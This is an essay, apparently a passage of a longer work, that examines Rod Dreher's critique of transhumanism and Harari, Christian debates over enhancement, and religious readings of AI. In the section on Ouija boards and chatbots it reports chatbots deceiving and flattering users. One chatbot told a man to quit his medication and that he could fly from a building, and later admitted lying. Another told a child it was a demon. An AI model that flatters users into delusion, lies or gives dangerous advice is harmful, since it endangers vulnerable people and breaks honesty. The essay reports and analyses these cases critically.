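A brain implant that lets a paralysed woman move a cursor or a robotic arm is a harder case. It restores her ability to act, but gives her a way of acting that no human body ever had. Much the same hardware could one day let a healthy person control a machine by thought. So whether the device heals or enhances depends on its use, which can change. Dreher sees this danger and, like Harari, expects genetic engineering to start in the name of healing. The New Atlantis' *Stop Hacking Humans* (2025) likewise calls for technology that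 heals people instead of hacking them. But medicine already does more than heal. A vaccine gives a healthy child a defence she did not have, and few people think it makes her less human.

Parents who choose among embryos do not alter any genes, so on a literal reading each child's nature is still received, not manufactured. First Things' *Eugenics Under the Flag of Choice* still objects that a child should be "begotten, not made", and should come to parents with an element of givenness. Noor Siddiqui, who founded an embryo-screening company, answers in an interview quoted by Public Discourse that this is a matter of "parental choice, parental freedom, and parental autonomy". Dreher's definition of eugenics requires the aim of creating a higher species. It plainly covers designing a child's genes and perhaps covers choosing embryos for intelligence, but it much less clearly covers avoiding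 a fatal disease. Many Christians would object to all of these practices because clinics discard the embryos that nobody chooses, but that is an objection to killing and does not depend on whether human nature is manufactured.

Mind uploading fails the test outright, since it would replace the body. Dreher dismisses it as Gnostic, and Curran rejects it too.

The distinction therefore works well in extreme cases, which few Christians needed help to judge. In the cases between, it depends on a further account of what health is, and ageing is the hardest of these. Muehlenberg quotes a Christian book on transhumanism, by Fazale Rana with Kenneth Samples, which says that Christians and transhumanists both see death as an enemy. A doctor who treats an eighty-year-old's heart disease is already fighting death, and she cannot work out from Dreher's premise when to stop.

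### Religion, myth or ideology

Harari's definition of "religion" causes problems for writers who borrow it because it is so broad. It doesn't require gods, so it includes communism, liberalism and Nazism as well as Islam. Dreher explains the definition fairly, using the Declaration of Independence as his example. But when he calls transhumanism an "idolatrous new religion", he must mean more than that it meets Harari's definition, since that alone would make the Declaration idolatrous too.

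The theologian Brent Waters, whom Muehlenberg also quotes, concedes that transhumanism is "not a religion in a formal sense". He instead uses Martin Luther's idea that a person's god is whatever she puts her confidence in, which is a narrower definition. By this test liberalism is usually not a god, because few people expect it to save them from death, but Kurzweil does expect technology to save him. An essay by a writer who went to Bible school, reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, compares Kurzweil's epochs with the theologians' history of the world, which also ends with incorruptible bodies.

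Bentz prefers to call Harari's story a myth, meaning a story about where people came from that also tells them how to live. In Harari's myth, evolution has left people unhappy and mortal, technology will rescue them, and the golden age lies in the future. Bentz borrows the political philosopher Eric Voegelin's idea that modern movements seek the eschaton, the final state of the world, within history and by human effort. *Homo Deus* does follow this pattern, but Bentz overstates Harari's commitment to it. He reads the sentence about history being full of "big mistakes" as permission to go ahead regardless of morality, when Harari is warning that the whole enterprise may be a mistake. Bentz also holds that religion comes back in disguise whenever people try to eliminate it. This claim is hard to disprove, since any secular story that people care about could count as the disguise.

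Most transhumanists deny that they are religious. Clay, in *Transhumanism and the Orthodox Christian Tradition*, writes that many of the most enthusiastic are "emphatically atheistic". *Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász, 2026) describes the scholarly dispute about whether they are right. The historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson calls transhumanism a secular faith, and points out that the biologist Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining the word in 1957, wanted a "religion without revelation". Boris Rähme replies that a religion involves a commitment to something supernatural, which most transhumanists lack, so transhumanism is better described as an ideology.

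Rähme also separates moderate transhumanists, who favour existing enhancements and want more research, from "profuse" ones, who speculate about hypothetical technologies. This distinction is more useful than a verdict on the whole movement. William Sims Bainbridge, a profuse transhumanist, has suggested that robots could carry a recording of your memories to a distant star and give you a new body there, which is a story of death and resurrection. Dreher's argument hardly applies to someone who only wants a drug to slow dementia. Horváth and Lovász similarly criticise Voegelin for grouping gradual reformers with utopians.

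Their own answer is that transhumanism can function as a religion when it gives people religious experiences. They use the psychologist William James's four marks of a mystical state: it is hard to put into words, seems to impart knowledge, soon passes, and feels as if a greater power has taken hold. Their best example is a woman who, after complications in childbirth, felt gratitude and love for the machines that had kept her and her son alive. But she was already a Mormon, so the religious character of her experience may have come from her existing faith. James himself reported metaphysical insights after inhaling nitrous oxide, which suggests that something can produce such experiences without being a religion.

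Greg Epstein, an ordained secular humanist, also makes the comparison with religion. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology industry. This makes it harder to dismiss Dreher's description as a believer's prejudice, though Epstein does not share Dreher's belief that Christianity is the true religion.

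### Christians who accept enhancement

If transhumanism and Christianity were rivals in every form, no one could consistently hold both. The Mormon Transhumanist Association says that people are meant to become co-creators with God, partly through technology. Dreher might answer that Mormon teaching differs too much from historic Christianity to count. But he would find it harder to say this of Curran, who rejects designer babies and uploading but thinks some enhancements could serve God's purposes much as sacraments do. Curran gives psychiatric medication as a present example, and would consider life extension if it gave people more time to grow in holiness. According to an essay in Christianity Today (2025), people can also keep believing in the same God while editing genomes, even to enhance human capacities, as long as they are clear about the purposes their tools serve.

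Other examples are weaker than they look. First Things' *Christian Transhumanist Is an Oxymoron* (2012) attacks a Presbyterian ethicist, Mark Douglas, for finding support for transhumanism in the Bible's promises of a future transformation. But Douglas also described Christianity, in terms Dreher could have used, as the belief that God is doing something new to us, so that we "neither can nor need to transform ourselves".

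Dreher argues that Christians who sympathize with transhumanism have fallen under the influence of modern Gnosticism without knowing it. This may be true of some, but it fails as a general explanation because it would turn every counterexample into further proof. Curran, at least, knows the difference between theosis and *Homo deus* and says where he thinks enhancement has to stop.

Members of Dreher's own Orthodox Church were also arguing about this question before Silicon Valley existed. Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian thinker who died in 1903, proposed that people should use technology to bring about the resurrection. Dumsday, in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*, calls this a radical Christian transhumanism. The theologian Sergius Bulgakov criticized Fedorov's proposal in 1917, in his first major work of theology.

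## How the critique shapes Dreher's case against AI

Near the end of his 2017 review of *Homo Deus*, Dreher says he gave so much attention to a book he considered a lie because Harari exemplifies "the way a lot of very smart people think". He adds that everyone else will have to live in the world such people build, whether or not they are right. Dreher was thinking mainly of genetic engineering, but his point applies at least as well to AI.

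The claim is true of institutions. A company whose managers believe software can do a clerk's job will dismiss the clerk, even if they later find out it can't. The claim is less true of the technology itself, because believing that minds can be uploaded doesn't make it possible.

Dreher also assumes that these elites believe roughly the same thing, and what they said in 2025 and 2026 only partly supports him. The investor Peter Thiel comes close to what Dreher had in mind. When Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him in 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. But Naked Capitalism's *Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (2025), a hostile account, relays the critic Émile Torres's view that Thiel wants a posthuman species with transformed biological bodies, while most of the other thinkers Torres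 discusses favour digital successors.

The heads of the AI companies often sound more frightened than devout. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026), the evangelical writer Russell Moore points out that the most influential of them agree their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why no one cares. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models.

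People who expect salvation from a machine do not usually talk like this. Yet the companies kept building, which fits Harari and Dreher's shared prediction that people will pursue these powers whatever the danger. A builder can behave this way without believing in *Homo deus*, as long as he believes a competitor will get there first. Dreher was right that everyone has to live with the builders' decisions, but those decisions require less shared faith than he supposed.

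### Technology as false enchantment

In *Living in Wonder* (2024), Dreher turns from the beliefs of AI's builders to the effects of their products on users. He calls the modern West disenchanted, meaning that people no longer sense the supernatural within the world. In an interview about the book with Lincoln Brown of PJ Media, he said that even for believers, God has become "a god of concepts in our head", when he should be someone they perceive in daily life.

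Dreher thinks people are right to want enchantment but that many look for it in the wrong places. He told Brown that dark enchantment is the occult, such as witchcraft. False enchantment includes psychedelic drugs, which he thinks give people real experiences of spiritual beings that are "not of God". False enchantment can therefore lead to dark enchantment. He also counts technology among the "false pathways".

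Dreher also calls the internet "a vast disenchantment machine", which seems to conflict with this. *A Christian Call to Re-Enchant the World*, a review by the philosopher Sebastian Morello in The European Conservative, gives his reason: the internet "destroys our ability to focus attention", and Dreher thinks people perceive God in the world chiefly by attending to it. The two descriptions are compatible if technology first weakens people's capacity for real enchantment and then supplies a substitute.

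The book also at least alludes to Harari. In *Make Christianity Spooky Again* (Christianity Today, 2024), the theologian Brad East quotes Dreher's sentence that "the story of modernity is of humankind exchanging meaning for power". By 2024, Dreher was using Harari's formula as his own summary of modern history.

Dreher also repeats the charge of Gnosticism. He writes that "the next step beyond transgenderism is transhumanism", which he defines as absorbing the human into a realm that technology can wholly control. The connection is doubtful. A person who has surgery to change her body evidently thinks the body matters a great deal, whereas someone who hopes to upload his mind wants to leave his body behind. Dreher would answer that both let the will decide what the body means, but that is also true of people who get tattoos.

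Dreher's argument about power is stronger. If matter has no meaning of its own, he writes, people become "putty in the hands of the powerful". *Ready for Weirdness*, a favourable review in First Things, praises him for this and pairs it with C. S. Lewis's warning that man's power to remake himself is really "the power of some men to make other men what they please". Dreher had the same worry in 2015, when he read Harari on elites who would learn to produce bodies and minds. The reviewer adds that the AI project rests on the idea that humans and machines do not essentially differ. Some people who build AI do believe this, but an engineer can write translation software without having an opinion on it.

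### Kingsnorth, Ouija boards and the chatbot

In 2015 and 2017, Dreher feared what human elites would do with technology. Since 2023, he has also asked whether something nonhuman might be acting through it. In *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile for The Atlantic, Worth (2026) connects *Living in Wonder* with Dreher's belief in a spiritual battle against modernity.

The writer closest to Dreher on AI is Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist who practised Wicca before he joined the Orthodox Church. Morello says that Kingsnorth has "considerably influenced" Dreher, and *Living in Wonder* draws on him for its account of how the English Reformation cut the link between heaven and earth by closing monasteries and banning holy wells. Kingsnorth opened an essay for The Free Press by calling the internet and its consequences a disaster for the human race. The magazine ran it the day after an essay by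 Marc Andreessen arguing that AI will save the world. Muehlenberg (2026), in *The Machine, AI, and Transhumanism*, quotes a later passage about a "new totalitarianism" without jackboots, which managers would run in the name of science. This closely resembles the soft totalitarianism Dreher described in 2020, so they had either reached some of the same conclusions separately or been reading the same people.

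Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness* quotes Kingsnorth's argument about demons, which starts from Christian belief. If demons exist and are always trying to draw people away from God, he argues, they will show themselves in the material world, and will do so through technology because it is the best way to get people's attention. A Christian can readily accept the first part. But the rest would apply to anything that holds people's attention, including television and football, and it gives no reason to think AI is a special case.

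Dreher and Paul Kingsnorth both use the image of the Ouija board, a lettered board used at séances to spell out messages from spirits. Moore (2025), in *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, introduces Kingsnorth's view of the internet as a giant Ouija board and of AI as an "invocation". *Demons and ChatGPT*, a June 2025 essay in First Things, credits Dreher with calling chatbots "high-tech Ouija boards". Coyne (2025), in *AI and the devil*, found a third writer, James Hirsen, calling AI a "digital Ouija board", so the image alone cannot show who influenced whom. The image also suits sceptics better than its users may intend, because psychologists explain that the players write the messages themselves, through small movements they don't notice making.

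Something similar probably happened in the case Dreher discussed in 2023, in which a boy suggested a character to a chatbot built to play characters and it went along with the story. According to RealClearReligion, the boy in the video asked the chatbot whether it was a disembodied spirit. After some back and forth, it said that it was a demon and that its father was Satan, but that it was a nice demon. Patheos' *Are Demons Using AI?* describes what appears to be the same case in more detail. The boy was thirteen, and the chatbot imitated celebrities. It told him, with smiley faces in its messages, that it was thousands of years old and liked to talk through AI because it had no body.

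Dreher returned to the subject in June 2025, after The New York Times reported on people who believed that ChatGPT was putting them in touch with hidden intelligences. Andrew Brown (2025) quotes Dreher's Substack post in *Are there really demons in the machine?*, a column for the Church Times. In the post, Dreher recalled C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, in which a group of scientists consult a severed head as an oracle, but the voice is really demonic. He wrote, "That's what I think AI might be, at least in part", which is more cautious than the headlines about his views suggest.

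The Times story is alarming even without a demonic explanation. One man asked ChatGPT whether he was living in a simulation, as in *The Matrix*. It told him that the world had been built to contain him and that he was waking up. It advised him to stop his anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see less of his friends and family, and it said he could fly from a high building if he truly believed it. When he began to doubt this, it admitted to lying. Brown concedes that the story has "a quality of malevolence", but he gives an ordinary explanation for it, that people have evolved to look for purpose in whatever they deal with and that chatbots are trained to pick up a user's cues. Companies also have a reason to make their chatbots agreeable. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots* says that programmers tuned ChatGPT for "sycophantic exchanges, no matter the topic".

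This explanation fits both cases, since the boy brought up spirits and the man brought up the simulation. It does not prove that demons had no part. A believer can always say that demons work through the training and the flattery, but then no reply from a chatbot could be evidence against that claim.

Dreher's own standard is stricter. He told Oppenheimer that he starts by doubting his own spiritual experiences, because he thinks accepting a false one is more dangerous than dismissing a real one. By that rule, the boy's chatbot should be doubted too. In the same interview, Dreher described a kind, well-educated friend who believed that God told him every day what to do, but who was really following his own desires. A flattering chatbot can lead people less imaginative than the friend to make the same mistake.

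East makes a related complaint about *Living in Wonder*. He agrees with Dreher about enchantment and has no trouble believing in miracles, but finds Dreher "too confident" on aliens, the government and Silicon Valley, and "too deferential to insiders". On aliens, he recommends doubting first and verifying afterwards. Less of Theory's *The Old Magic is Still About*, by contrast, credits Dreher with a good balance between gullibility and excessive scepticism. The hedges in the June 2025 post, such as "might" and "at least in part", are some evidence for this kinder verdict. Dreher is less guarded in the book, at least where he writes that Baal, Ishtar and Moloch "have returned".

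### Whether the argument needs demons

A person could accept the argument that transhumanism is a rival religion while thinking that a chatbot is only software, because its premises concern shared stories, the promises of technology and a human nature that people receive. Several Christian critics of AI take more or less this position. The Patheos blogger religionprof (2026), in *Religion And Rogue AI*, worries that people "will treat the work of their hands as divine", the biblical complaint about idols. The New Atlantis' *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI* treats devoting one's hours and days to something as worship, and argues that society already worships its technology and shuns those who do not. The Christian Century's *The price of AI's techno-religious promises* describes workers and the environment as the new faith's sacrifices.

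*Demons and ChatGPT* has the most developed version of the argument. It starts with Augustine's account of ancient diviners, who saw patterns in entrails or the flight of birds. The patterns meant nothing, but the diviners' vices disposed them to see messages, and demons encouraged the mistake. The harm came from the "misuse of attention". A chatbot predicts what the user expects, and the user supplies the attention and the interpretation, so its confident answers reflect her own appetites. She then lets it judge for her. The essay leaves open whether demons are present in any given case, because the user is harmed either way. It recommends the old remedy of watching where one's attention goes, and treating AI as a tool that one has no obligation to trust.

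The essay's weak point is its claim that ChatGPT "will never be able to make a judgment", which is hard to maintain now that AI systems do original research. But its argument about attention still holds, and may even become more pressing. A user has good reason to defer to a machine that is usually right about tax law and chemistry, and she may keep deferring to it when she asks whether to leave her husband.

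Dreher has a further reason to prefer this version. *Living in Wonder* rests on the belief that God is everywhere present and fills all things. Dreher writes that a priest who blesses water adds nothing to it, but makes it more fully what it already is, "a carrier of God's grace". Morello objects that the world is fallen and needs grace from outside, and that Dreher sometimes makes Christianity sound like a superior kind of paganism. The belief also complicates the case against AI, because if all matter carries grace, so do the chips in a data centre, and it is unclear why demons should enter through them in particular. Dreher could reply that the danger lies in how people use the machine and what they seek from it, which is close to the argument about misused attention.

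Dreher's claim about demons changes the remedy. Better design, better habits and some laws should help if the trouble comes from flattery and from companies that profit by it, but if spirits are the cause, a safety test would miss them and a Christian should turn first to prayer. The claim also gives secular readers an excuse to ignore the rest of what Dreher says, including his points about power.

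Other Christians welcome AI. In *Logos-Like Machines*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, Primeau (2026) makes a Christian case for AI and expects the technology to invite serious conversation about "man's nature and destiny". Dreher's ten years of arguing with Harari and Silicon Valley are a small piece of evidence that it does.

### Dreher and Harari as critics of AI

By 2023 Harari was warning about AI in terms that Dreher's readers might have found familiar. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his Economist essay, where he wrote that, as far as anyone knows, people wrote all the anonymous messages behind the QAnon conspiracy theory and bots only spread them. In future, he wrote, a cult might revere texts by a non-human author. In a speech that spring, which Snopes transcribes, he described an alien intelligence able to exploit "the weaknesses,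 biases, and addictions of the human mind". First Things describes Augustine's demons as exploiting people in much the same way.

Some Christian outlets reported these warnings as a plan. One website claimed that Harari wanted AI to rewrite the Bible and produce religions that are "actually correct". Snopes rated this false, which is right about the speech, but it also said that he had never used the words "actually correct". *AI can write a new Bible* (CNE.news, 2023) reports that he used them in a Portuguese interview, "with a smirk". The joke seems to be that many religions credit their holy books to a superhuman author, and that a religion with a book by AI would be the first to be correct about this. A believer may well find the joke insulting, but Harari was not proposing that AI write such a book.

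Harari went further at Davos in January 2026, saying that "if religion is built from words, then AI will take over religion" (Digital Watch, transcript of *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). His main example is Judaism, which he says gives people authority for learning the words in its books. He adds that an AI can easily remember all of those books, which no human can. Then he asks whether spirituality is only words. He notices nonverbal feelings in his own thinking, such as pain and love, and says there is "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything. He concludes that the place of humans will depend on how much they value such feelings and a wisdom that words cannot express.

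Harari's view of words is surprisingly close to Dreher's in *Living in Wonder*. Dreher writes that "we cannot think our way back to enchantment", and he distrusts churches that rely on clever sermons and arguments. If Harari is right, a church built around preaching is more vulnerable to AI than one built around fasting, icons and communion, because an AI can write a sermon but cannot fast. The two men still disagree about what lies beyond words, which Harari thinks is human feeling and Dreher thinks is God.

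Harris, another conservative Christian, saw nothing to worry about. In *Dear Globalists, AI Won't Defeat Christianity*, Harris replied to the Davos speech that AI is an "imperfect tool" and that a tool cannot replace God. It is sound Christian doctrine that a tool cannot replace God, since the Word is Christ and not a text. But the description of AI as a tool is out of date, because AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Dreher and Harari both describe AI more accurately, as something that can act on people.

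Dreher's and Harari's remedies have little in common. The Jewish Independent's *Yuval Noah Harari warns AI can create religious texts* (2023) reports that Harari urged tighter oversight and regulation. At Davos he told leaders that they must decide soon whether to recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, sue and run companies. He also treated the rival religion Dreher describes as a practical legal question, asking what a government would do if AIs with that status founded a religion with millions of followers, and whether freedom of religion would cover its AI priests.

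In *Living in Wonder*, Dreher advises readers to get offline, pray and look for beauty. An Orthodox priest once told him to say the Jesus Prayer, a one-sentence plea for mercy, five hundred times a day, and he credits the practice with curing a chronic illness. For churches, he recommended the Benedict Option in 2017, calling it "the only viable strategy" because he believed the coming changes would destroy any church that could not withstand them.

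This fits badly with his claim that everyone will have to live in the world the builders make. A parish can keep phones out of its school, but it cannot decide whether a company run by an AI may sue its members. Dreher would fairly reply that the communities are meant to keep people Christian inside that world, not to get them out of it. But this leaves others to shape that world, and Harari's proposals are at least addressed to the people who make its laws. His proposals have the opposite gap, because a law against AI persons would do nothing for someone who is content to spend her evenings with a chatbot.

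Katelyn Beaty raises a different problem in Religion News Service's *Rod Dreher's 'Living in Wonder' is a cry for mystery* (2025). She says that parts of the book "veer conspiratorial" and thinks it naive to treat Orthodoxy as a way around modern life. She points out that Orthodoxy's growing popularity among young American men owes a great deal to videos and podcasts. Dreher accepts that there is no going back to the Middle Ages, and a man who finds a church through YouTube may still learn to pray there. This suggests that the technology Dreher blames for disenchantment can also lead people to religion.

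Pope Leo XIV makes a Christian case that puts more weight on institutions. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI (Newsweek, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, November 2026). In October he warned scientists that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, and he called on institutions, especially international ones, to put known ethical principles into practice (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026).

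### The technology wing of the American right

Dreher's politics make his position on AI more awkward. He told Oppenheimer that he neither likes nor respects Donald Trump but supported him in 2024 because he thought the other side was worse. That put him in a coalition with Andreessen, the subject of his "Dr. Evil" post in 2015. Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* (2025) describes R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things, weighing what religious conservatives give up by allying with Andreessen and Elon Musk, who believe in overcoming matter through technology.

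Dreher has a more personal connection to the vice president, JD Vance. East recalls that an interview with Dreher in 2016 helped make Vance well known. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* reports that Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Dreher had said in the Oppenheimer interview that he saw no political solution to the West's loss of shared meaning. He may be right about that, but governments are still making decisions about AI, and some of the people making them are his allies.

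By September 2025, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, AI had turned the rift between the "tech right" and social conservatives into a "gaping chasm". Burning Shore's *God is a Fiery Accelerant* instead describes transhumanists and traditionalists on the right converging in a Christian transhumanism that looks to technology to hasten the last days. Its author had also expected the two groups to collide, and admits that he was wrong. If he is right now, the transhumanism that Dreher sees as a rival religion is inside the churches, as Dreher already feared in 2017.
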